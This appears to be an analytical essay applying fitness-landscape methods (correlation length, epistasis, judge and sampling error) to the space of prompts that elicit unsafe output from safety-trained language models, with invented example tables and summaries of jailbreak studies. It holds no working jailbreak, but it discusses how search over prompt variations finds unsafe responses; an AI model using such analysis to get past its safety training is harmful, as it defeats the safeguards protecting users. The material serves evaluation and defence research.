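# How rugged is the landscape of prompts that elicit unsafe behavior from language models?

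## Prompts, neighbors and scores: what the landscape consists of

Fitness-landscape methods describe how a score changes between a candidate and similar candidates, called its neighbors. Biologists developed these methods to study evolution, with genotypes as the candidates and reproductive success as the score. Computer scientists later applied them to search problems such as routing and scheduling. The methods can also describe prompts, if the score is the chance that a prompt elicits unsafe output from a language model. The landscape is smooth if neighboring prompts have similar scores, so that a series of small improvements leads to unsafe output. It is rugged if neighboring prompts have unrelated scores and a series of small improvements often stops at a prompt that no small change can improve.

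A language model samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Safety training is further training that makes refusals of harmful requests more likely. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes it as raising the odds of safe completions (sampled answers) against unsafe ones. This lowers the probability of an unsafe completion without bringing it to zero. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its training taught it to refuse.

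Evaluators usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a given attack produces output that a judge deems unsafe within a set number of attempts. The judge may be a person, but it is nearly always another model because there are millions of completions to label. A related measure is simply the share of responses that are unsafe. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied eleven known attacks to eight models with downloadable weights. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on unmodified requests to 18.65% under attack, although three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses.

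Averages like these don't show where the dangerous prompts lie relative to one another. A rate of 18.65% could come from a few prompts that nearly always work or from many that work occasionally. The prompts could form one cluster next to ordinary requests or be scattered where no step-by-step search would find them. These arrangements call for different defenses, and distinguishing them requires a definition of the landscape.

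### From gene combinations to prompts

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a landscape in 1932. His paper starts from a counting problem, according to Pigliucci (2008) in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*. Even with the thousand or so genes that biologists then assumed, the possible gene combinations outnumber the particles in the universe, and any population occupies a tiny fraction of them. Wright drew small cases as polyhedra with a gene combination at each corner. The largest has 32 corners, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. He then drew his best-known figure, a contour map with peaks and valleys. Selection moves a species up the nearest peak and keeps it there, even if there are higher peaks across a valley.

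Pigliucci thinks Wright's map did real damage. Wright estimated that a faithful picture would need about 9,000 dimensions, and genotypes can't be arranged side by side on a flat sheet so that the contour lines mean anything. The warning also applies to prompts. A 50-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has about five million neighbors one token swap away. Intuitions from hill walking, where a valley ahead blocks the way, may fail badly in a space with millions of directions to try.

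Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* defines a landscape as a set of configurations, some notion of which configurations are near or accessible from which, and a function that gives each configuration a number. For prompts, that means a set of prompts, a rule for which prompts are neighbors, and a score for each prompt. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) uses the same definition and applies it to strings of zeros and ones, where two strings are neighbors if they differ in one position. A local optimum is a configuration for which no neighbor has a better score. Some fields maximize the score and others minimize it, but flipping its sign converts one problem into the other.

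Stadler adds that the term "landscape" should apply only where the score is a property of the candidate and stays roughly constant over time. A prompt's chance of eliciting harm meets that condition only if the evaluator fixes everything else: the model version, any hidden instructions placed before the prompt, the judge, and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. In one of Biroli's experiments, the share of completions flagged as unsafe for the same set of varied prompts rose from 3.1% at a temperature of 0.5 to 5.6% at 1 and 9.8% at 1.5. Retraining the model or changing its filters creates a new landscape, and measurements of the old one may not transfer.

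*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses "landscape" in a second sense. Its "energy landscape" lies inside the model's process of generating an answer and has a safe basin and a harmful basin with a barrier between them. Biroli's barrier model is of the same kind. In the analysis of prompts, a basin of attraction is instead the set of all starting prompts from which a given local search ends at the same local optimum. Such a search changes a prompt step by step and keeps the changes that raise the score.

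### Three choices that change the answer

Jones complains in *One Operator, One Landscape* that people adopt the landscape imagery so quickly that they skip the questions they would have asked about a duller term. For a landscape of prompts there are three such questions, about the prompts themselves, their neighbors and their scores, and each has several defensible answers.

The most literal choice of candidate prompts is the set of all token strings, which is exact but hopelessly large and mostly gibberish. Another option is to use embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. Distances between embeddings are easy to compute, and one can move by any amount, but a point in that space may not match any text a person could type. Some safety measurements already use this space. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) reports that adding random noise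 to the embeddings disturbs jailbreak prompts more than it disturbs ordinary user prompts, a difference that can be used to detect jailbreaks. The jailbreaks in that comparison came from one automated search method, so jailbreaks in general might be less fragile.

The third option is to describe a prompt by a short list of features that it either has or lacks. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, few enough to score them all, and the space has the same shape as Wright's polyhedra. The drawback is that somebody has to pick the features. Brooks, Desai and Carlson (2026) studied the biological version of this problem in *Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes*. Experimenters often measure every intermediate between an ancestor and an evolved descendant. In most of the simulated landscapes, choosing mutations that had occurred along a successful adaptive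 path gave fewer local maxima and more accessible paths than choosing mutations at random. An evaluator who takes a known jailbreak apart and switches its ingredients on and off is selecting features in a similar way, and would probably see a less rugged landscape than the typical one.

The neighbor rule matters at least as much. Each way of changing a candidate defines its own landscape, as Jones's title states. Two prompts that mean the same thing in different words are far apart if a step is a token swap, but adjacent if a step is a paraphrase. Paraphrases are also awkward steps, because a rewriting tool may often turn prompt A into prompt B but almost never turn B into A. In Stadler's framework, one can account for this by replacing the yes-or-no rule with probabilities of moving from one candidate to another.

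Biroli's measurements give some idea of how much the results depend on the rule for what counts as a neighbor. The study varied the same 100 harmful requests to the same model in two ways, with small character edits and with noise added to the embeddings. The median chance that a completion would count as unsafe was 1.2% for the character edits and 4.4% for the embedding noise at its main setting. The size of the change also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, making the noise about 30% larger raised the median rate from zero to 18%. So the neighborhood of a prompt can be almost entirely safe or frequently unsafe, depending on the radius the experimenter picks.

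Biroli did not test paraphrases. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) studies ordinary prompt optimization, where the aim is good performance on a task. It treats paraphrases as neighbors and finds that slightly rewording a good prompt can make it fail dramatically. Whether harmful prompts are equally sensitive to wording is a separate empirical question.

The default score here is harm probability, the chance that a judge deems one sampled completion of a prompt unsafe. An alternative is graded severity. Maple and colleagues, for example, have responses graded on how far they legitimize a harm and how far they enable it. The two scores can rank prompts in opposite orders. A prompt that always draws a vague, mildly harmful answer scores higher on probability, but may score lower on severity, than one that only occasionally draws a detailed harmful one.

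Another alternative is a surrogate training loss, a number computed from the model's token probabilities that an automated search tries to reduce. It takes little compute to calculate and changes by small amounts, which makes it convenient to analyze. But *TACS* (Xiao, 2026) found that such a loss can keep improving while the actual success rate hardly changes, so a smooth loss landscape is weak evidence that the landscape of harm is also smooth.

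### An invented example, and three things safety training might do

The table below uses invented numbers to describe eight versions of one request. A three-digit code shows whether a version has (1) or lacks (0) each of three unspecified features, so 101 has the first and third but not the second. A step adds or removes one feature.

| Version | Harm probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.02 |
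| 100 | 0.10 |
| 010 | 0.05 |
| 001 | 0.04 |
| 110 | 0.03 |
| 101 | 0.06 |
| 011 | 0.20 |
| 111 | 0.60 |

If a developer trains the model further and the overall ASR falls, at least three different changes could explain the drop. Each can be measured if the set of prompts, the neighbor rule and the judge stay fixed.

Harmful output may have become rarer after training. Testing this requires comparing the sum of harm probabilities over all prompts before and after training. In the table, this sum is 1.10, or about 0.14 per prompt. For real prompts, the sum needs weights, because counting every possible string equally gives a very different total from counting each prompt as often as users send it.

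Harmful regions may have become *smaller*. A harmful region is a connected set of prompts whose scores all exceed a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.15, the table has one region of size two, made up of 011 and 111. The threshold is also a choice, and at 0.08 version 100 would form a second region by itself.

Or the harmful prompts may have become harder to reach by local search. We can measure this by counting the paths from a harmless starting prompt on which every step raises the score. Three features can be added to 000 in six orders. In three of these, the score rises at every step to 111: second, third, first; third, first, second; and third, second, first. The other three fail because the score drops on the step to 110 or 101.

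The three quantities can move separately, as a few small edits to the table show.

| Change to the invented table | Total harm probability | Size of region above 0.15 | Rising paths from 000 to 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| 111 cut to 0.30 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| 011 cut to 0.14, 111 raised to 0.66 | 1.10 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 001 cut to 0.01, 100 raised to 0.13 | 1.10 | 2 | 1 of 6 |

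The last row should worry a defender. An evaluator who tests only with step-by-step search might well record fewer successes there and call the model safer, even though the total amount of harm in the landscape is unchanged and an attacker who picked versions at random would succeed as often as before.

Deciding among these possibilities for a real model would take a full set of landscape measures: how quickly scores become less similar with distance, how features interact, where the local optima and their basins are, and which paths rise. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have computed all of these on a jailbreak objective. Software for such measures exists, and *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) applies one package to biological data. For prompts, the nearest work concerns ordinary task performance. Hintze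 (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, measured how similar the scores of prompts are at different distances in embedding space. *SAGE* (2026) fitted a related statistic to between 58 and 96 prompts on each of three tasks. All of these prompts had at some point ranked among the best in a search, so the worry about biased selection applies there too. Biroli did use a jailbreak objective, but measured how harm probability varies among random variations of a request, without following steps from one variation to the next.

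### Noise and judges can make a landscape look rugged

An evaluator estimates a prompt's harm probability by sampling *n* completions, counting the *k* that the judge flags, and reporting *k/n*. If the true probability is *p*, this estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Most prompts have a small *p* on a safety-trained model, so when an evaluator samples only a handful of completions per prompt, the judge usually flags none of them and occasionally flags one.

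In the invented table, the true score doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 in the step from 000 to 001. With 20 completions of each version, the measured score rises in only about 43% of repeated experiments, stays the same in 40% and falls in 17%. The evaluator would need roughly 580 completions of each version for the gap to be twice its standard error.

Such errors don't cancel over a whole landscape, but tend to make it look more rugged. If all eight versions had the same true harm probability, the landscape would be perfectly flat, but noisy measurement would still rank them at random. Each version has three neighbors and so a one-in-four chance of ranking above all of them, which means that the evaluator would find two local optima on average (breaking ties at random). The invented table also has two, at 100 and 111, but those are real, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish the two cases by counting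 peaks. With ten features instead of three, a flat landscape would show about 93 peaks on average.

Biologists ran into this problem earlier. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, cites Song and Zhang's finding that error in estimating fitness makes a landscape look more rugged than it is. Biologists have used two remedies that would also work for prompts, and both depend on repeating measurements. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* filtered out noise, which raised the agreement between duplicate experiments (R², where 1 is perfect) from 0.86 to 0.98. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* uses a cruder rule, counting one variant as higher than its neighbor only if the gap exceeds the noise seen across three replicates.

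The number of completions needed depends on the model. Biroli estimated this by splitting the completions of each varied prompt into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. With 32 completions per variation, at most 44% of the variance in log harm rates among variations of a request reflected real differences for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and the rest was sampling noise. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 94%, because its harm rates differed much more between variations. A study that uses one sample size for every model could therefore report that some models have rougher landscapes than others only because it measured some models less precisely.

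Sampling more completions reduces noise, but it takes more compute and doesn't correct a judge's errors. Maple and colleagues found that model judges tend to label safe responses as unsafe, and Biroli's audit found a severe case. Biroli used two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, to label the same completions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench 0.3%. Biroli then labeled 500 completions by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 unclear cases. After weighting for how common each kind of verdict was, Biroli agreed with only 14% of Granite's unsafe labels and 79% of HarmBench's.

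HarmBench is more precise than Granite but misses more harmful completions. Of the harmful completions that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%. Both judges also missed some. Of the 96 audited completions that neither had flagged, 3 were harmful. A rate based on three labels is uncertain, with an interval from 1% to 9%, but unflagged completions made up 3.8 million of the 4 million in the run. A rate of 3% would mean nearly 120,000 harmful completions among them, compared with some 29,000 among those that either judge flagged. Even at 1%, more harmful completions would be unflagged than flagged. Biroli counted partial and degraded harmful answers as harmful, which probably explains some of these misses.

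Whether judge error distorts the shape of a landscape depends on how much the error rates vary between prompts. If the judge catches a share *s* of harmful completions and mistakenly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, a prompt whose completions are harmful with probability *p* has a measured score of *s·p* + *f*·(1−*p*). When *s* and *f* are the same for every prompt, and *s* is larger than *f*, the scores move closer together but keep their order, so peaks and rising paths remain. Totals and region sizes still change, and comparisons between models might too.

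The audit suggests that the error is very uneven across requests. Of the completions that only Granite had flagged, 2 of 97 were harmful on the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, compared with 11 of 90 on the other requests. For the 20 hardest requests, the measured harm probability was mostly Granite's false-alarm rate, about 1.4% of completions.

In the invented example, a single blind spot in the judge is enough to change the apparent shape of the landscape. Suppose the judge is perfect except on version 011, where the harmful answers take some unusual form and it catches only 15% of them. The measured score of 011 falls from 0.20 to 0.03. Version 010 then wrongly appears to be a local optimum, and two of the three rising paths to 111 no longer seem to rise at every step. Sampling a million completions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result. Human labeling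 would catch the mistake if the sample included answers the judge passed as well as answers it flagged, and was drawn separately from different parts of the landscape.

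## Correlation length: how far similar prompts behave alike

The invented table has only eight versions of a request, so one can simply look at every score. Real sets of prompts are far too large for that, and landscape analysis usually begins with an average instead: how similar are the scores of two prompts that lie a given number of steps apart? Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and uncorrelated fitness landscapes and how to tell the difference*, measured this with a random walk. The walk starts at a random candidate, moves to a random neighbor, then to a random neighbor of that one, and so on, whether the score rises or falls. The autocorrelation ρ(*d*) is the correlation between scores that are *d* steps apart on the walk:

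ρ(*d*) = (E[*f*(*t*)·*f*(*t*+*d*)] − E[*f*(*t*)]·E[*f*(*t*+*d*)]) / Var[*f*(*t*)]

Here *f*(*t*) is the score at step *t*, E is the average and Var is the variance. A prompt's score predicts the scores of prompts *d* steps away well when ρ(*d*) is near 1, and hardly at all when it is near 0.

On many landscapes the correlation shrinks by about the same factor with each step, so that ρ(*d*) = ρ(1)^*d*. The correlation length, −1/ln ρ(1), then describes the whole curve. It is the number of steps over which the correlation falls to about 0.37. A ρ(1) of 0.9 gives a length of 9.5 steps, and a ρ(1) of 0.5 gives 1.4. Stadler instead defines the length as the sum of the correlations at all distances, including zero, which gives 10 and 2 for the same landscapes. Published lengths are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same definition.

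The formula works only if each step is chosen independently of the score and the walk can reach every candidate from every other. The series of scores must also have the same statistics wherever the walk starts, a property Weinberger calls statistical isotropy. The correlation must decay roughly exponentially, or no single length can summarize it. Weinberger checked the theory on N-k landscapes, artificial ones in which each of N sites adds an amount to the score that depends on its own state and the states of *k* other sites. With 96 sites and walks of 2,048 steps, the measured correlation lengths were 25, 11 and 1.4 steps for *k* = 2, 8 and 48, compared with predictions of 31, 11 and 1.4.

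Prompts probably break the isotropy condition. A walk that starts from a plainly worded harmful request may pass through a long run of refusals, while one that starts from a known jailbreak passes through a mixture of refusals and harmful answers. The measured ρ(1) then depends on where the walk starts. Some researchers also break the rule about steps on purpose. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) uses "selective" walks to sample the part of the space that its search algorithm would visit. This is reasonable, but the result describes the landscape as sampled by one kind of search, and an attacker who searches differently may encounter a different landscape.

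### The invented example has no correlation length

The eight harm probabilities in the invented table have a mean of 0.1375. For each of the twelve pairs of neighbors, we multiply the two scores' deviations from the mean. The average of these products divided by the variance is ρ(1), which is about −0.05. A negative number has no real logarithm, so this landscape has no correlation length.

Version 111 causes this. It alone accounts for 80% of the variance, and two of its three neighbors, 110 and 101, score below the mean. Its pairs with those two neighbors lower the sum by more than the other ten pairs raise it.

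A ρ(1) of −0.05 puts the invented landscape closer to a randomly shuffled one than to a purely additive one, where each feature changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others. According to a formula in Stadler, an additive landscape with *n* features has a ρ(1) of 1 − 2/*n*. With three features that is only 1/3, for a correlation length of 0.9 steps, even though no landscape is smoother. Shuffling the eight scores at random among the versions would give −1/7, or −0.14, on average. These benchmarks change with the size of the space. With 100 features, an additive landscape has a ρ(1) of 0.98 and a correlation length of about 50 steps. A correlation length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length for an additive landscape of the same size.

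*ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the undefined logarithm by taking the absolute value of ρ(1). This would give the invented table a length of 0.32 steps. It would also make a landscape with a ρ(1) of −0.9, where neighbors have nearly opposite scores, look as smooth as one with 0.9. The paper's walks ran over code that a language model wrote to solve routing problems. The average correlation length, from three walks of 40 steps each, was 1.28 when the model commented on its earlier attempts and 0.28 when it did not. A length of 0.28 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero because a 40-step walk over pure noise typically gives values 0.16 above or below zero.

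### The same task can look smooth or rugged

Hintze made the most detailed measurement on real prompts, and it concerns ordinary task performance. A model from Meta's Llama 3.2 family followed each prompt to find errors in short statements. The 100 test cases covered ten categories, such as grammar, logic, physics and facts, and each case had a correct statement and a copy containing one error. A second Llama 3.2 model compared the first model's responses with the right answers, and the prompt's score was the first model's accuracy.

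Hintze built two sets of prompts. The first has 1,024 prompts, one for each possible combination of the ten categories. Each starts with the same instruction and then tells the model to pay attention to the categories in its combination. The second has 1,000 prompts from a novelty search, an algorithm that keeps rewriting prompts and favors those farthest from their nearest neighbors in embedding space. Hintze then correlated the accuracies of pairs of prompts at each cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The *d* in ρ(*d*) is therefore a distance in embedding space here, since this stage involved no walk.

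In the systematic set, the correlation decayed smoothly with distance. In the diversified set, it was low at short distances, peaked at around 0.3 and then fell, so moderately different prompts had more similar accuracies than closely related ones did. Most individual categories showed the same pattern in the diversified set, with content omission as a possible exception. In the systematic set, the correlation decayed smoothly for some categories but had no simple pattern for others.

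Hintze also simulated someone tinkering with a bad prompt. Random walks started from the 50 worst prompts in each set and moved to any prompt within a maximum distance, and Hintze recorded the best accuracy each walk reached. In the systematic set, a maximum distance of 0.063 was enough to raise accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. In the diversified set, accuracy stayed near 0.086 until the maximum distance reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to 0.54.

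At least some of the small-step walks' failure in the diversified set comes from gaps in the sample. The closest prompts in that set are 0.102 apart, so a walk with a smaller maximum step could not move at all. Hintze takes the failure as confirmation that small steps get trapped at local optima, but it probably isn't. The walks did stop after ten steps without improvement, but they accepted every move, uphill or downhill, so a peak could not hold them.

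Hintze plots the correlation for the "smooth" systematic set on a scale that ends at about 0.15, compared with 0.6 for the diversified set. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* uses a rule of thumb that counts any correlation above 0.15 as smooth, so the systematic set would barely qualify. Its correlation curve has a regular shape, but one prompt's accuracy is a very weak predictor of its neighbor's.

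Both sets had the same model, task, scoring and measure of distance, so the difference must come from how Hintze chose the prompts. One reason is that the two sets cover mostly different distances. Pairs in the systematic set are between 0.002 and 0.385 apart, and pairs in the diversified set are between 0.102 and 1.225 apart. The diversified set therefore has no pairs as close as those with the highest correlations in the systematic set. Novelty search is also designed to avoid similar prompts, so the diversified set's correlations at its shortest distances may come from only a few, unusual pairs.

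The other reason is that a correlation compares shared variation with total variation, and the total depends on which prompts are sampled. Nearly all the systematic prompts scored between about 0.40 and 0.65, whereas the diversified ones ranged from near zero to above 0.6. With some 200 statements per prompt, each measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.035. This sampling noise makes up a large share of the differences in the systematic set but a small share in the diversified one. Hintze concludes that ruggedness is not an intrinsic property of the task, which seems right for this statistic.

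### Clusters and the semivariogram

A related problem arises in *SAGE*, which compares three ways of searching for better prompts. Its prompts cluster in embedding space according to the search strategy that produced them, and the strategies differ in average accuracy. Suppose one cluster averages 70% and another 80%, with a standard deviation of about two points within each. The global mean is 75%, so nearly every pair drawn from both clusters has one prompt above the mean and one below, and the correlation at that distance is −0.86. The value is negative because the calculation measures prompts against the global mean instead of their own cluster's average, not because differences in wording make distant prompts behave in opposite ways.

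*SAGE* uses a semivariogram instead, a tool from geostatistics. For all pairs of prompts at distance *d*, it takes half the average squared difference in accuracy:

γ(*d*) = ½ · average of (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)²

The formula does not use a global mean. If the landscape has a single mean and variance, γ(*d*) equals the variance times 1 − ρ(*d*), so it rises as the correlation falls. *SAGE* divides the pairs into 15 groups by distance and fits the curve *c*₀ + *c*₁(1 − e^(−*d*/*a*)). The nugget, *c*₀, is the difference that remains between almost identical prompts. The range, *a*, serves as the correlation length because the fitted correlation falls to 0.37 at that distance.

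The three tasks were Formula (turning descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions), FiNER (labeling financial terms), and AppWorld (completing multi-step jobs in simulated apps).

| Task | Prompts | Fitted range (cosine distance) | Fitted correlation at 0.1 | Fitted correlation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
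| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Accuracy on FiNER stayed similar over almost four times the distance. The embedding software truncated 13 long FiNER prompts, but excluding them only changed the range to 0.64. These distances aren't comparable with Hintze's because the two studies used different embedding models.

The semivariogram solves only part of the cluster problem. In the example with averages of 70% and 80%, pairs within a cluster give a γ of about 4 and pairs across clusters about 54, so the curve still climbs at whatever distance separates the clusters. The fitted range may therefore partly measure the distance between the search strategies' writing styles. The exponential curve also can't rise and then fall, so it would have missed a hump like Hintze's. *SAGE* treats the nugget as measurement noise, but a real jump in accuracy between near-identical prompts would also contribute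 to it.

*SAGE* also argues that ruggedness alone doesn't predict which search works best, because Formula and AppWorld have almost the same range but different winners. The evidence for this is thin, since the winners beat the runners-up by only about two items on a test of 200 (one percentage point) and one item on a test of 168 (0.6 points).

### Why harm probability may behave differently

Both studies measure task accuracy, so they offer no direct evidence about harm. The influence of sampling should carry over to harm, because it comes from the arithmetic of correlations and not from the task. Collections of known jailbreaks often contain families of prompts that share a structure. If those families differ in average harm probability, using a single global mean will produce the same spurious negative correlations.

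The fitted ranges and the hump at 0.3 are much less likely to carry over. An accuracy score averages over many test items, so a change of wording that flips the model's answer on one item barely moves the score. The harm probability of one request isn't averaged this way, so a change of wording can affect it more.

Refusals might make changes in behavior even more abrupt. If a model refuses until some internal quantity crosses a threshold and mostly complies after that, most small changes to a prompt will have no effect, but a few will change the outcome completely. This is an inference, but it fits the sharp rise in harm that Biroli saw in Llama-3.1-8B after a modest increase in embedding noise.

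A second invented example shows how such a threshold affects the correlation length. Suppose a request can have any of ten features, and its harm probability is 0.9 if at least eight are present and 0.01 otherwise. Of the 1,024 possible versions, 56 have the higher probability. Of the 5,120 possible steps between neighbors, 360 (7%) cross the threshold and change the harm probability by 0.89, while the rest leave it unchanged. The harm probability has a ρ(1) of 0.32 and a correlation length of 0.9 steps. Yet the number of features present, which fully determines the harm probability, has a ρ(1) of 0.8 and a correlation length of 4.5 steps.

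ρ(1) is also 0.32 on a landscape where 40% of the variance comes from additive effects of the features and 60% from a random number drawn separately for each version. Almost every step on that landscape changes the score, so a local search always has a difference to follow, even if it is often misleading. On the threshold landscape, 83% of versions have six features or fewer, and all their neighbors have the same score as they do, so a search starting from one of them gets no guidance from harm probability. But from any version with seven features, three of the ten possible steps succeed immediately. A defender would want to know which of the two landscapes a model has, but the correlation length is the same for both.

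Theoretical work on N-k landscapes gives a more general reason for caution, because two landscapes can have the same correlation at every distance and still trap local search to different degrees. *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) shows that the autocorrelation depends on how many sites interact in each group, not on which ones. However, which sites interact does affect the number of local maxima and how easily evolution can reach the highest one.

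### How to measure it on a jailbreak objective

In *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, Huang, Mao and Li (2024) avoided the sampling problem by choosing 15 to 20 settings in each of three software systems and testing every combination on a grid of values, under 32 different workloads. The 86 million measurements, each averaged over ten runs, took about six months. The performance of even adjacent configurations was only weakly correlated. Because they measured every combination, an unlucky sample can't explain this result, although it still depends on which settings they included.

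An evaluator could do the same with a short list of prompt features. Ten features give 1,024 versions of a request, and sampling each one 128 times would take about 131,000 completions. Thirty requests would take 3.9 million, roughly the size of Biroli's run. Everything except the prompt has to stay fixed.

Free-form prompts can't all be enumerated, so the evaluator needs a rule that generates them without using their scores. Some walks should start from plainly worded requests, because a collection of successful jailbreaks leaves out the refusals around them. Hintze's result is a reason to use more than one way of generating prompts. If two generators give different correlation curves over the same range of distances, the curves reflect the generators at least as much as the model.

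Each request should also get its own correlation curve. If one request elicits harmful answers 20% of the time and another 0.1%, any two wordings of the same request will look alike in the pooled data. The landscape would then seem smooth even if wording had erratic effects within each request.

Sampling noise, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation in proportion to its share of the variance. Biroli's upper estimate for Gemma-2-9B with 32 completions is that 44% of the variance is real. At that share, a true ρ(1) of 0.9 would appear as 0.40, and a correlation length of 9.5 steps as 1.1. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the real share from two separate batches of completions, much as Biroli did with random halves, and dividing the measured correlations by it. With 128 completions, the real share for Gemma would rise to about 76%, so the correction would be much smaller.

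To account for thresholds, the evaluator should publish the distribution of single-step changes in harm probability next to the curve. In the ten-feature example, this distribution would show that 7% of steps change the score, and that they change it by 0.89. Error bars should come from resampling whole requests, since many pairs share a prompt and are not independent. Benchmarks from shuffled scores and from an additive landscape of the same size require no further completions, and they show whether a given ρ(1) is high or low for that set of prompts.

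## Epistasis: how changes to a prompt interact

A correlation length shows how quickly scores become unrelated, but not which changes to a prompt are responsible. Any departure from an additive landscape comes from epistasis, the geneticists' word for cases where the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present.

With two features there are four versions of a prompt: 00 has neither feature, 10 and 01 have one each, and 11 has both. Pairwise epistasis is

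ε = *f*(11) + *f*(00) − *f*(10) − *f*(01)

Epistasis, ε, is the effect of making both changes minus the sum of their separate effects. In the invented table of eight versions, the first feature raises the harm probability of version 000 from 0.02 to 0.10, and the second raises it from 0.02 to 0.05. If the effects added up, version 110 would score 0.13. It scores 0.03, so ε is −0.10. When the third feature is present, the harm probability starts at 0.04. The first feature alone raises it to 0.06, the second alone to 0.20, and both together to 0.60, so ε is +0.38.

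The size of ε matters less for a search than whether a change ever reverses direction. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review the biologists' vocabulary for this. In magnitude epistasis, each change keeps its direction and only the size of its effect varies. In sign epistasis, a change raises the score in one setting and lowers it in another. If both changes in a pair reverse each other's direction in this way, the epistasis is reciprocal. The invented table has all of these types:

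| Features | Third feature of the table | ε, probability | ε, log odds | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | absent | −0.10 | −2.2 | reciprocal sign |
| First and second | present | +0.38 | +1.4 | magnitude |
| First and third | absent | −0.06 | −1.3 | sign (one change) |
| First and third | present | +0.42 | +2.3 | sign (one change) |
| Second and third | absent | +0.13 | +0.8 | magnitude |
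| Second and third | present | +0.61 | +4.4 | reciprocal sign |

"Third feature of the table" means whichever feature is not in the pair. Scores assigned at random would also produce each type a third of the time on average, which fits the near-zero correlation between neighbors in this landscape.

For every pair, ε is 0.48 higher when the remaining feature is present. That difference is the third-order epistasis, an interaction among all three features that no pair accounts for. Fourth-order and higher interactions are defined in the same way. Counting the constant and the single effects, *n* features have 2ⁿ such terms, the same as the number of scores. The complete list of terms therefore contains the same information as the landscape, as *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography* points out. Ten features have 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 terms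 of higher order.

Each additional order also doubles the number of noisy scores in the calculation. With 100 completions per version, the standard error would be 0.043 for the −0.10 in the table and 0.083 for the third-order value of 0.48.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found a third-order interaction on a real jailbreak objective, meaning that a third component of the jailbreak changed how two others interacted. Averaged over four models, the combined effect of the two was 35.0 percentage points higher than the sum of their separate effects without the third component, and 9.2 points lower with it. However, the labels behind these figures are uncertain. If every response in a residual category could count either way, the first figure could be anywhere from +11 to +52 points and the second from −42 to +12. If the uncertain judgments can vary as well, either figure could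 be positive or negative.

### Probabilities or log odds

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). On this scale, the two interactions between the first and second features become −2.2 and +1.4, so the negative one is now larger in magnitude. Averaged over the third feature, the interaction is +0.14 in probability but −0.43 in log odds, so an evaluator could report that the same two features help or hinder each other, depending on the scale.

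Both scales are valid: differences in probability measure extra unsafe completions, and differences in log odds measure the factor by which the odds change. Suppose an unmodified request has a harm probability of 1% and each of two features multiplies the odds by ten. Either feature alone gives about 9%, and both together give 50%. In probability, the combination is 33 points higher than adding the separate effects would predict. In log odds, there is no interaction, because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Biologists call this pattern global epistasis. A defender who sees only the 33 points might build a special filter for the combination, even though making the model less likely to give harmful answers in general would weaken it just as well.

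Ceilings create the opposite illusion. If two features each raise the probability of an unsafe response to 60%, together they can't raise it to 120%, so their epistasis measured in probability is almost certain to be negative.

Some work on ordinary prompts suggests that the effects of prompt changes are closer to additive on log scales. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) took a prompt with three slots and two options for each, measured all eight versions, and split the variation by order of interaction. In its main experiments, the effects of such cues on the log odds of an answer were largely additive. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) applied two standard prompt changes separately and together, and the combined shift in log-likelihood correlated at 0.987 with the sum of the separate shifts. But a high correlation doesn't establish additivity,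 because a combined shift that was always half the sum would have a correlation of 1.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar shortfall, using a different measure of how far the response moved. Two cues about the user, given together, had only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate effects. None of these studies involved refusals, and a model's switch from refusing to complying may behave quite differently.

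Log odds are also hard to use on well-defended models, where many versions yield no unsafe completions, because the log odds of zero are undefined. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but then 0 out of 100 becomes −5.3 and 0 out of 1,000 becomes −7.6. The estimated epistasis would therefore depend on how many completions the evaluator sampled.

Sign epistasis does not depend on the choice between probability and log odds, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves which changes raise the score and which lower it. Peaks and rising paths also depend only on that order, so an evaluator who wants to know whether local search will get stuck can use either scale and check only whether each change raises or lowers the score.

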